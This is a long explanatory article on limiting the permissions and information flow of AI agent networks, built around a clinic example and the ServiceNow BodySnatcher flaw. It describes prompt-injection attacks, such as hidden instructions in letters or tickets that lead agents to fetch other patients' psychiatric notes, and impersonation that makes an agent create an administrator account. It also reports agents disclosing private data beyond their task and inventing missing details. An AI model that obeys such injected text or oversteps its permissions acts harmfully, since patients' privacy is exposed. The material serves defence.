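Participants in the July meeting also discussed agents, called orchestrators, that create temporary subagents. Karthik Rampalli said these subagents often use the orchestrator's credential, so their requests appear to come from the orchestrator. At the clinic, a helper that the front-desk agent created to read attachments could request a chart under the front-desk agent's name. Rampalli proposed recording the delegation at each step. Other participants responded that existing techniques should prevent credential sharing, for example by requiring an agent to prove that it holds a private key. That would stop a subagent on another machine from using a copied token, but it would not help if the subagent ran inside the orchestrator's program and could have that program sign its requests.

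A separate July session considered a new working group on communication between agents. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), participants favoured forming the group by 154 to 51 in a non-binding show of hands, but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. The plan left identity to WIMSE and the group responsible for OAuth. Naveed Ihsanullah objected that those groups deal with expiring credentials for running programs, whereas an audit has to identify who was responsible for an agent long afterwards. The clinic can cover this gap itself by keeping past owners' names in its inventory, with dates.

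### BodySnatcher

In AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, Aaron Costello describes how an outsider with no account could use a flaw in ServiceNow's platform to impersonate any user and run agents with that user's privileges. The platform accepted weak proof of identity and then gave the caller access to agents. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-12420.

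ServiceNow lets outside programs, such as a company's chat application, pass messages to its assistant. The program presents a secret, and ServiceNow then links the sender to a user account. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it gave them the same secret at every customer, so the secret could not identify which program, or even which company, was calling. These connections required only the user's email address to link the account. This bypassed the single sign-on and multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone) that customers had set up.

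Costello considered the impersonation by itself a fairly small risk, since an attacker could send messages but not receive the replies. The agents made the risk critical because they could carry out a task even if the attacker never saw a reply. In his demonstration, an agent created a new account with administrator rights.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. On 12 January 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), which lists the flaw as critical. The Hacker News reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts. Customers that run their own systems need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

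ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the powerful record management agent that Costello had used. A company could still have the same weakness in connections it built itself. AppOmni therefore recommends multi-factor authentication whenever a system links an outside identity to an account, and argues that this would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. If each customer had had a different secret, a stolen one would have exposed only that company. But whoever held it could still have impersonated all the company's users, because an email address would still have counted as proof of identity.

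AppOmni also advises customers to review agents before deployment and switch off those that nobody has used for 90 days. An attacker could use the flaw to start any active agent that the impersonated user was allowed to run, even one the company had never deployed to a chat channel.

### A genuine agent with an attacker's instructions

Better proof of identity would have stopped BodySnatcher, but not Costello's other attack on ServiceNow, in which a planted ticket led one agent to enlist another. The administrator in that test had logged in properly, both agents were genuine, and the ticket's author was a real user with a valid account.

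The same could happen after Ana logs in. Suppose she attaches a letter from someone who claims to be her insurer, and the letter contains hidden instructions to collect her psychiatric notes. The front-desk agent reads the letter and asks the records agent for the notes. Every check in the clinic's sequence succeeds, because the front-desk agent has a valid certificate and token, runs the approved version of the software, and has Ana's authorisation to act for her.

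Keeping credentials away from the model does not prevent this either. Kasselman and colleagues rule out giving the language model any access to credentials, so that injected instructions cannot make it reveal a key. But the program that holds the credentials still cannot distinguish a request based on the letter from one based on Ana's own words.

The token limits the damage if the records agent enforces it, because a token for Ana should open only Ana's chart. To protect the notes in that chart, the records agent also has to restrict the front-desk agent to its one question about blood tests.

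## Limiting each agent to the permissions its task needs

To restrict the front-desk agent to one question about blood tests, the clinic needs a rule for what the records agent may open each time. The rule can use the rights of the person who started the request, the agent's own rights, or both sets of rights plus the needs of the task.

### Three rules for an agent's authority

Suppose Sam, the clinic's administrator, asks the front-desk agent to deal with an email from Ana, who wants to move her check-up. Sam can read and correct every chart, export records and give colleagues access. The records agent's key lets it read every chart but change nothing. The task requires one fact from the charts: whether Ana needs a blood test first. The email also contains a hidden instruction to fetch another patient's psychiatric notes.

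| Rule | What the records agent may do for Sam | Can it fetch the other patient's notes? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's full rights | Read and correct every chart, export records, give people access | Yes |
| The agent's own fixed rights | Read every chart | Yes |
| The overlap of the two, before narrowing | Read every chart | Yes |
| The overlap, narrowed to the task | Find out whether Ana needs a blood test | No |

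Of the rules in the table, only the narrowed overlap stops the confused deputy. Under the others, the records agent is already allowed to fetch the notes, so the attacker only has to get it to fetch them. ServiceNow's agents followed the first rule by default.

An agent should have only the permissions in U ∩ A ∩ T, where U is the set of operations open to the user, A the set open to the agent and T the set the task needs. Even without the task limit, the overlap between the user's and agent's rights helps when the user has few rights. If a receptionist who can't read charts starts the request, the agent can't fetch them either, even though its own fixed rights would allow it. The task limit matters most when an attacker waits for someone with broad rights, as in OMNI-LEAK.

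The overlap can also block useful work. The receptionist could no longer find out through the agents whether Ana needs a blood test, which reception staff have to know to book her appointment. The clinic would have to give receptionists that one permission explicitly.

The hardest part is working out T, because Sam's request to "deal with this email" does not name any records. If a model works out the task by reading the email, the attacker can influence the answer. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for programming agents that avoids this by setting a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent has seen any files or tool output. When the agent delegates, it proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get, which must fall within the ceiling. More simply, the clinic could let Sam choose "move an appointment" from a short menu and have a program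 look up the permissions for that kind of task.

The limit has to cover more than the choice of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also applies least privilege to each step, the details of a call, the amount of data returned and the authority a sub-agent receives. For the records agent, this means allowing only a call that contains Ana's patient number and returns yes or no. A chart-reading tool that accepts any patient number and returns the whole chart would be too broad, even if the task needs a fact from a chart.

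A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in published permission catalogues. For example, the chart database might offer one permission that opens Ana's whole chart and another that shows the blood-test field for every patient. Either would be enough to answer the question, but neither includes the other. The clinic would have to decide which exposure is worse or, preferably, create a narrower permission.

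The agent's model should not decide which permissions a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

### How authority passes from one agent to the next

Once a program has worked out the permissions for the first agent, the network has to keep them from growing as that agent delegates work to other agents. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for token exchange, allows delegation, in which the new token names both the user and the agent acting for that user. It also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the user, so a database that receives it cannot distinguish an agent's request from the user's own.

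Sam's request could pass through the clinic as follows:

1. Sam logs in and approves the task. The authorisation server gives the front-desk agent a token that names Sam as the user and the front-desk agent as the actor. It allows the agent to move Ana's appointment and ask about her blood test, and it expires in ten minutes.
2. The front-desk agent sends this token back to the server and requests one for use at the records agent. The new token allows only the question about the blood test and expires in two minutes.
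3. The records agent checks the token and exchanges it for one that the chart database will accept. This third token names Sam as the user, the records agent as the current actor and the front-desk agent as an earlier actor. It opens one field in Ana's chart.
4. The database checks the token's signature, expiry time, recipient and permissions, then returns the field.

Each token allows less than the one before, but RFC 8693 does not require this, so the clinic has to configure its server to refuse any exchange that would add a permission. The server also has to narrow the permissions during the exchange, because the standard tells services to decide access based on the user and the current actor, and to treat the names of earlier actors as information only. The database therefore cannot use the front-desk agent's name in the history to limit what the records agent may do.

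Cancelling a token does not automatically cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it. If Sam withdraws the approval after step 2, the second token may still work until it expires, which is at most two minutes later if the server never lets a new token outlast the one it replaces. The database could prevent this by checking with the server before every query that the token is still valid, but then a server failure would also stop the agents from reading charts.

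A token that stays valid after its task is done is a risk even if nobody withdraws approval. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. If the records agent gets its answer in three seconds, the third token could still be valid for almost two minutes. The program should cancel it as soon as the answer arrives.

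Developers often request more permissions than they need. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web do this. Some developers also check permissions too rarely. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that if a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, an intruder can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited popular agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but did not, by default, authorise each call. An organisation that builds on such a framework has to add the check itself, and the program should block the call if the check fails to run.

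### Roles, attributes and mandatory rules

One way for the clinic to write its rules is role-based access control, which grants permissions by job, so every agent with the role of records assistant can read charts. Administrators can easily understand and review such rules, but a role has to cover everything its holder might do. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan criticises the usual practice of giving an agent all the tools its role might need, whatever the task.

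Attribute-based access control allows or denies a request based on facts about it. At the clinic, a rule could allow access when the patient in the token matches the patient on the chart, the field is the blood-test field, and the patient has an appointment to reschedule. This limits access much more closely to what one task needs. It also relies on those facts being right, so an error in the appointment system could give an agent access to a chart it shouldn't see.

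Mandatory access control applies a central policy to everyone, and neither Sam nor an agent can waive it. Under discretionary control, Sam could choose to share a chart with any agent. An organisation can write a mandatory policy in terms of roles, attributes or both.

Noyan proposes combining a limit on the permissions each role can have, a program that classifies the current task, and a list of permissions that no agent may hold together. In the clinic, the role limit would prevent the records agent from ever changing a chart, the task classification would restrict it to Ana's blood test, and the list would prevent any agent from both reading whole charts and writing to outside addresses.

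### Three systems that enforce limits

Researchers have built several systems that check an agent's actions before they take effect. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control system with rules based on attributes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent to a list of permitted tool calls that changes during the task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest set of OAuth permissions an agent's plan needs and asks the user to approve it.

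The table uses results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions.

| System | Successful attacks on AgentDojo | Effect on ordinary work | Evidence from agent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | 39.1% without it, 0% with it | 68.3% of tool calls correct, compared with 73.0% without it, on a different benchmark | One case study of a confused deputy |
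| Progent | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it | Little change in tasks completed | One test with seven agents |
| MiniScope | Not tested | Tasks took 1–6% longer | None |

In SEAgent, each tool has labels that show what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or runs something, how sensitive it is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal. As the agents work, SEAgent records the paths information takes between users, agents, tools and databases. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks this record against a set of forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many trusted agents lie between them.

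SEAgent addresses cases where a second agent hides the origin of a request. In the case study, a malicious search agent asked a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The smart-lock agent had permission to do so, but SEAgent blocked the call because the request had started with an unverified agent.

Ji and colleagues ran only this one case because they found no large benchmark for confused deputies, so the 0% in the table does not cover that problem. They also measured speed and the quality of the agents' work on ordinary multi-agent travel and mortgage tasks. They ran these tasks without labels or rules, so the results cannot show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation.

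Ji and colleagues call the overall loss of accuracy modest, but on tasks that needed two tools, the share of correct calls fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. These figures are for a version with SEAgent's memory component. In a separate test without that component, SEAgent did slightly better than an unprotected agent on tasks that needed one tool or at least three, and worse on tasks that needed two.

An organisation would have to adapt SEAgent's rules before using them. One rule blocks every email after an agent reads highly sensitive personal data, which could prevent the clinic from telling Ana that she needs a blood test. SEAgent also permits any call that matches none of its rules, so a wrong label or a forgotten path could let an unauthorised call through. For charts, the clinic should instead block any call that no rule permits.

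Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted calls, including details such as the recipient of a message. Ordinary code enforces the list and blocks any call that doesn't match it. The model can propose changes as the task develops, and a program called a solver then proves whether the new list would permit anything the current one does not. Progent applies a narrower list automatically but needs approval for a wider one.

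The paper's informal definition of a wider list does not cover a change that removes one permission and adds another, so an organisation that builds such a system should require approval for any change that permits a new call.

Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% while automatically approving every wider list, to imitate a careless user. The result therefore depends on how well the model wrote the lists, not on anyone refusing an expansion. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attack succeeded. On ASB, a second benchmark, Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

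*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing its rules by hand, and because its automatic updates rely on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The criticism appears to concern an earlier version of Progent. The solver resolves the second problem if someone reviews the expansions of permissions, but not if the system approves them all.

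Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a network of a coordinator and six specialist agents, including ones for email, banking and web browsing. Progent blocked more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. All seven agents worked for the same user, so Progent used a single list for the whole network. Such a list protects the network's boundary but does not separate the agents from each other. Progent can also give each agent its own list, but the experiment did not test this.

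Progent checks only tool calls. If the records agent puts a psychiatric note in its reply to the front-desk agent, Progent doesn't check that reply unless the software treats it as a tool call. Preventing this kind of leak requires controlling the flow of information as well as the agents' actions.

In MiniScope, the agent first submits its plan. A program compares the plan with each service's published permissions and finds a minimal set that covers the plan. The user can allow these permissions once, for the session or permanently, or refuse them. The agent receives only a session token, and MiniScope adds the real credential to a call after checking it.

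Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the permissions. Leading commercial models found the minimal set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. Ordinary code did this more reliably, with almost no delay. Zhu and colleagues also found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more permissions than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector only had tools for reading messages, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete them.

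MiniScope defines "minimal" by counting operations. Permission to read psychiatric notes, which is one operation, could therefore count as smaller than permission for five harmless calendar operations. An organisation can replace the count with its own measure of sensitivity, and the clinic would need to do so.

MiniScope also can't stop an attacker who stays within an approved permission. If Sam lets an agent send email, an injected instruction could change the recipient. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops, and they left networks of agents to future work.

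### When only the prompt sets the limits

The strongest evidence against relying on least privilege comes from an experiment with agents that fill in web forms. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a summary of the information it was supposed to use. The agent could also open more sensitive material, such as the user's account pages or medical documents. The form asked for information missing from the summary, and its help text encouraged the agent to add optional details.

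The website contained no hidden instructions, and the agents were still working on the user's task. But many searched the sensitive material for the missing item and then put other private details into the form. Some disclosed information about relatives or travelling companions. Cheong and colleagues tested three agent frameworks and four kinds of task, with ten runs for each combination of framework, model and task. They report average disclosure of about 37%. This score measures how much the agents disclosed in the tasks they completed, not the share of runs that leaked.

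They then added least-privilege instructions to the prompt. In the milder version, they advised the agent to avoid unnecessary access. In the strict version, they specified which sources it could open and told it to leave unavailable fields blank.

| Instructions | Tasks completed | Completed without unauthorised disclosure | Share of completed tasks with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 10.3% | 75% |
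| Mild | 38.3% | 20.8% | 46% |
| Strict | 29.8% | 23.3% | 22% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For the strict version, 29.8 − 23.3 = 6.5, which is 22% of 29.8. The paper's introduction instead gives the disclosure rate under strict instructions as 77% of completed tasks. That figure appears to count every run except those that succeeded without disclosure, including runs in which the agent never completed the form.

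The size of the drop in completed tasks is less certain, because the paper gives two completion rates for agents without these instructions: the 41.1% in the table and 52.8%. The higher rate would make the drop much larger, and Cheong and colleagues do not explain the difference. The instructions reduced disclosure without stopping it, and fewer tasks succeeded whichever rate is used.

On the medical form, strict instructions eliminated disclosure, but the completion rate fell from 41.7% to around 30%. The agents still opened sensitive documents but no longer submitted their contents. On the form for returning a purchase, the instructions improved both privacy and performance, because the agents spent less time on irrelevant pages.

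Cheong and colleagues conclude that least privilege is necessary but not sufficient. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the agents were told not to use the sensitive material but could still open it, which is not least privilege by the usual definition. An agent without a credential for the account pages could not have copied anything from them.

Permissions are hard to limit when an agent works in a logged-in browser. The agent can often reach everything in the user's account, and few websites offer a login restricted to one order or one booking. To enforce a limit, an organisation would need a separate account for the agent, or a program between the agent and the site that blocks pages the task doesn't need.

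Blocking access also leaves an agent without information it may need, so it may guess. On the job application form, three models made up an email address when they lacked the real one. If a program refuses the front-desk agent's question about Ana's blood test, the agent might assume that the answer is no. The software should therefore refuse clearly and send the task to a member of staff, and it should not accept an appointment until it has an answer from the records agent.

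Cheong and colleagues also tested a check that runs just before the agent submits the form. A second language model compared each field with the approved summary and cleared optional fields that went beyond it. This removed over 96% of both kinds of disclosure they measured, without reducing the number of completed tasks. The check left required fields alone, and one model sometimes put private details in them. Because the website decides which fields are required, an organisation should keep its own list of what each kind of form may receive. The check also relies on a model's judgement, so it gives less certainty than a permission that ordinary code enforces.

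Many organisations still rely mainly on limits built into the model. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Only a quarter named explicit permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option, while instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio said this is because it is hard to define what a new agent should do. He said organisations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

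### Dividing a network into small teams

Permissions can be dangerous in combination even when they are well enforced. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve access for another agent, so he assesses each agent together with those it can influence through messages or shared files. A link between agents represents possible influence, and the organisation chooses how serious that influence must be to count. The method therefore identifies groups of agents to examine but does not prove that an attack would work.

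Small teams reduce the number of such combinations. If all four clinic agents can call each other, there are 4 × 4 = 16 agent-to-permission pairs. If the clinic puts the front-desk and scheduling agents in one team and the records and messaging agents in another, with no calls between teams, each team has 2 × 2 = 4 pairs, for a total of 8. Separating only the records agent from the other three gives 3 × 3 + 1 = 10.

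The second arrangement has more pairs but protects charts better. In the first, the agent that reads charts shares a team with the agent that sends messages outside the clinic, so a mistake by either could disclose a chart. The clinic should therefore decide which permissions to separate before it counts pairs.

Complete separation would also stop the front-desk agent from asking about Ana's blood test. The clinic could allow one exception, a form that accepts a patient number and returns yes, no or a refusal. An intruder could do much less with this form than with a free-text conversation between the two agents. Each new kind of request would need a new form, which is reasonable for a clinic with a few routine tasks but could be too slow for a team of research agents.

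### Human approval and approval fatigue

An organisation cannot list in advance every action an agent might take, so a person can decide whether to allow those not on the list. Too many approval requests lead people to approve without reading, so the number of requests is a security issue.

The best figures available cover how many prompts people see, but not how many mistakes they make when tired. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent and found that 18–60% needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At those rates, if the clinic's agents handled 200 requests a day, staff would see 36 to 120 prompts. Grouping similar operations under one permission reduced the number of prompts. One simulated user saw a quarter as many as under a system that asked about each type of operation separately.

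Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval. This supports a design in which a program handles everything within the approved task and consults a person only when an agent needs more authority. The figure is not directly comparable with MiniScope's rate, since one request can involve several updates or none.

In GapLeak's scenario, a user who approves the finished form sees it only after the agent has opened the sensitive documents. Cheong and colleagues therefore recommend oversight when an agent tries to open a new source. At the clinic, Sam should see a request such as "The records agent wants to open psychiatric notes for a patient other than Ana" before the chart opens. A program, rather than a model, should write that request.

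Many organisations are requiring human approval for fewer AI actions. In the survey that Zorz describes, 70% of respondents said they let AI take actions that would have needed approval a year earlier. That may be reasonable for routine work with enforced limits, but 62% also agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

### Official guidance in 2026

Government agencies are more cautious. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the joint guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May. The guidance tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. One example it gives of excessive access is a calendar program that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The clinic's scheduling agent has the same fault if it can read every appointment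 when it only needs to move one.

The agencies also want people to approve high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Further Australian advice in July recommended isolating agents, strictly controlling how they interact, and increasing their autonomy only as confidence in the safeguards grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that organisations may need a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

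These recommendations fit the experimental evidence, but they do not specify how to combine a user's rights with an agent's or how to calculate which permissions a task needs. The May guidance also limits agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which is stricter than many businesses will accept. On a strict reading, the clinic should not have an agent that reads charts.

The guidance also advises organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive tasks. The clinic could replace the records agent with an ordinary program that takes a patient number, checks one field and returns yes or no. That program would not read emails or interpret instructions, so a hidden instruction in Ana's email could not make it open anyone's psychiatric notes. The front-desk agent could still handle conversations with patients, where a language model is most useful.

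## Controlling what information one agent passes to another

A yes or no about Ana's blood test is still a fact about her health, and the front-desk agent has it as soon as the program replies. The chart's permissions control who can open the chart, but not where the answer goes next. The front-desk agent can repeat anything in its context to any agent it can message. Similarly, a nurse who is allowed to read a patient's chart could describe it to the patient's employer, but the clinic trusts the nurse to know that this isn't allowed. An attacker may be able to influence an agent's judgement, so a program outside the model has to enforce the limit.

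### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control is a long-established way to restrict what one agent passes to another. Each piece of data carries one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness. Whatever an agent produces from the data inherits both labels, and a program checks them before the result moves anywhere. *SPA* (2026) explains that secrecy labels keep sensitive data from destinations not authorised to receive it, and trust labels keep unreliable data from influencing actions that require reliable input.

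Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, show how labels can take the form of lists. R(x) lists everyone who may read x, and W(x) lists everyone who may have written it. When an agent combines x and y, the result has the labels

R(xy) = R(x) ∩ R(y) and W(xy) = W(x) ∪ W(y).

When text combines two sources, only someone who may read both may read the result, and anyone who could have written either source could have influenced it. Suppose the records and front-desk agents may read a diagnosis, and the front-desk and messaging agents may read an appointment time. Only the front-desk agent may then read a sentence that contains both.

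The program then lets a message through only if everyone who can read the channel is on the message's list of readers. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that led to the action came from trusted sources.

### A diagnosis in three messages

Suppose Ana's chart shows that she has bipolar disorder and takes lithium, a drug that requires regular blood tests. The clinic's label lets Ana, her doctors, and the records, front-desk and scheduling agents read the diagnosis. The label excludes the messaging agent because its texts go to a phone Ana shares with her family. Suppose also that the records agent explains its answer instead of returning only yes or no.

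| Message | Content | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent to front-desk agent | Ana needs a blood test because she takes lithium for bipolar disorder | The chart's label | Passes |
| Front-desk agent to scheduling agent | Book a long appointment for a patient on a mood stabiliser | Inherited from the first message | Passes |
| Front-desk agent to messaging agent | Tell Ana that her lithium test is on Tuesday at 10 | Inherited from the first message | Stopped |

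The second message does not name the illness, but it has the same label as the first because the software labels everything the front-desk agent writes after reading the diagnosis. Rewording like that in OMNI-LEAK therefore cannot remove the label.

However, the program would also have stopped a third message that said only "Your appointment is on Tuesday at 10". Researchers call this problem label creep, where restrictive labels spread through a network until they block harmless work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that when a model combines data from several sources, the software can currently only assume that the output carries the labels of all those sources.

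Someone with the authority can remove a label from a particular message, which is called declassification. Sam could read the harmless text and release it, but doing this for every appointment would soon lead to approval fatigue. It is usually better to keep the diagnosis out of the front-desk agent's context.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, brought this approach to AI agents. Both use a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). One model plans the work and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but cannot call tools. The planner refers to the text by a variable name, so it can pass the text on without reading it.

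In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues developed, the planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the organisation's rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that this makes CaMeL more resilient to unfamiliar attacks than filters that look for suspicious wording. It also warns that some features of Python make it hard to prove where information can flow, and suggests a simpler language designed for security.

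FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planner choose its next step after each tool result. It hides a result only if the result's label is more restrictive than the label on the planner's current context. If the planner needs information from hidden text, the quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The answer's label records the format, so a rule can accept a yes or no drawn from an untrusted email but reject a free-text answer. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no carries too little information to deliver an injected instruction.

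This would help with the letter from Ana's supposed insurer. The quarantined model would read the letter and return only whether it concerned an appointment, so the hidden instructions would never reach the planner.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. They compared it with an unprotected agent and with one that used labels and rules but hid nothing. The attack counts below exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

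| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and rules only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, agents completed 84% of tasks without protection, 42% with labels and rules alone, and 50% with FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over labels and rules alone grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Protection would probably reduce task completion even less with current models, since many failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary tool calls.

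A better model cannot recover all the lost tasks, because many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a rule against acting on untrusted text has to block. Most travel tools could run on untrusted input as long as no secrets leaked, so labels alone did not reduce the number of travel tasks completed.

The protection came from the rules enforced outside the model, since FIDES still let 21 attacks through without them. But the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A clinic won't know the attacks in advance when it decides which fields an outsider could write to. If it wrongly marks one of those fields as trusted, the rules won't protect it from attacks through that field.

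### Reducing label creep

Later systems try to keep restrictive labels from spreading. In *APPA* (2026), an agent can start a temporary branch of itself to read sensitive or untrusted material. The branch takes on the restrictive labels and returns an answer in a fixed form, while the original agent's labels stay unchanged. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the system's usefulness score ranged from 64.2% to 91%.

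*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two systems for links between agents. Multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another, so the data never enters the receiving planner's instructions. At the clinic, this would let the scheduling agent receive "book a long appointment" as an instruction and the patient's details as sealed data. SafeFlow attaches risk labels to a graph of tasks, messages, tool calls and agents.

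Network layout also affects label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls and counted the calls that introduced a high-secrecy label or ran under one. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, a central hub raised the share of such calls about 5 percentage points above the unavoidable level, a hierarchy about 4 and a ring about 3. A fully connected network added nothing, because no agent had to relay data for others and pick up their labels.

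This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who recommended sparse layouts because an attacker recovered less from distant agents. But their networks had no labels, so every extra link was another place where data could leak. If a program checks labels on each link, a direct connection may be better. The clinic's records agent could then send a diagnosis straight to the scheduling agent, so the front-desk agent, which also has to write to patients, would never read it.

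However, the extra links have to be monitored, and a fully connected network of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Gregory and colleagues also found that giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced label creep in every layout. The clinic already does this with its separate records agent. Their simulation used no language model, and it counted a call under a restrictive label as lost usefulness even if a real system would have allowed it. The results are therefore better for comparing layouts than for predicting how many tasks would fail. Even the ideal layout lost some usefulness, so a real network would still need declassification.

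### FLOWSEAL

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) presents FLOWSEAL, which leaves part of the declassification to a language model. It is designed for a personal agent that holds someone's private records and deals with outsiders. The owner first registers each sensitive record and who may receive it. A program then intercepts every call that would write or send something, allowing calls to trusted recipients and blocking calls to blacklisted ones. For any other recipient, if the agent may have used a record that the recipient has no right to, a separate model compares the records with the proposed text and answers only "safe" or "blocked". This model never sees the conversation with the outsider, so the outsider cannot persuade it that the disclosure is routine.

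The researchers tested FLOWSEAL on live Gmail and Notion services, where 0% of protected facts leaked, compared with 34.7% under PrivacyChecker, a defence that advises the agent but cannot block a write. The test was small and used only one kind of attack, which disguised a request for private facts as the clean-up of a shared page. The accounts belonged to the researchers, and the people in the records were fictional. The test counted a leak only when a fact appeared word for word, so it could have missed paraphrased leaks.

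In simulations of 105 scenarios, each run three times, three new attacks extracted 44–76% of the protected facts from an agent with detailed written instructions to ask for consent, but only 0.5–2.3% from one with FLOWSEAL. When the researchers removed FLOWSEAL's interceptor and kept its other parts, leakage under one of these attacks rose from 0.5% to 28.4%.

The protection had little effect on tasks that needed no private data. Agents with FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of them, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. But in a test where the owner would consent to sharing if asked, agents with FLOWSEAL disclosed only 32.7% of the facts they should have, compared with 61–86% for the other defences. They asked for consent less often, so a clinic using this design might send referrals without the details a specialist needs.

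Shim and colleagues prove that FLOWSEAL lets no protected record reach an unauthorised recipient unless its checking model makes a mistake. They identify paraphrase as that model's main weakness. In one failed run, a health detail leaked because nobody had registered it. They exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so FLOWSEAL would have to supplement a system such as FIDES rather than replace it. They also state that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, but the FIDES paper describes a separate program that checks each call.

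### RECONS

RECONS searches the messages themselves for protected values, so nobody has to register each record. Ogundoyin and Ikram built it for ordinary oversharing between agents, and it handles each message in three steps:

1. A detector looks for protected values, using patterns for items such as account numbers and a language model for facts expressed in prose.
2. A program looks up whether this recipient may have the value.
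3. If not, the software encrypts the value, replaces it with a pseudonym, rewrites the passage or deletes it.

At the clinic, the scheduling agent could receive a patient's name while an outside laboratory received a pseudonym in the same message. The researchers ran 405 scenarios in six layouts, in which protected values appeared 34,884 times. They compared RECONS with blanket redaction, which deletes every detected value, and with Presidio, an open-source tool that detects and removes personal data.

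| Protection | Unauthorised disclosures that remained | Authorised disclosures that got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0% as reported |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.81% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

The 0% in the first row cannot be right under the paper's definition, because an unfiltered message also delivers everything to authorised recipients. The comparison of authorised disclosures uses only 303 values, and the difference between RECONS and blanket redaction comes from 10 of the 405 scenarios.

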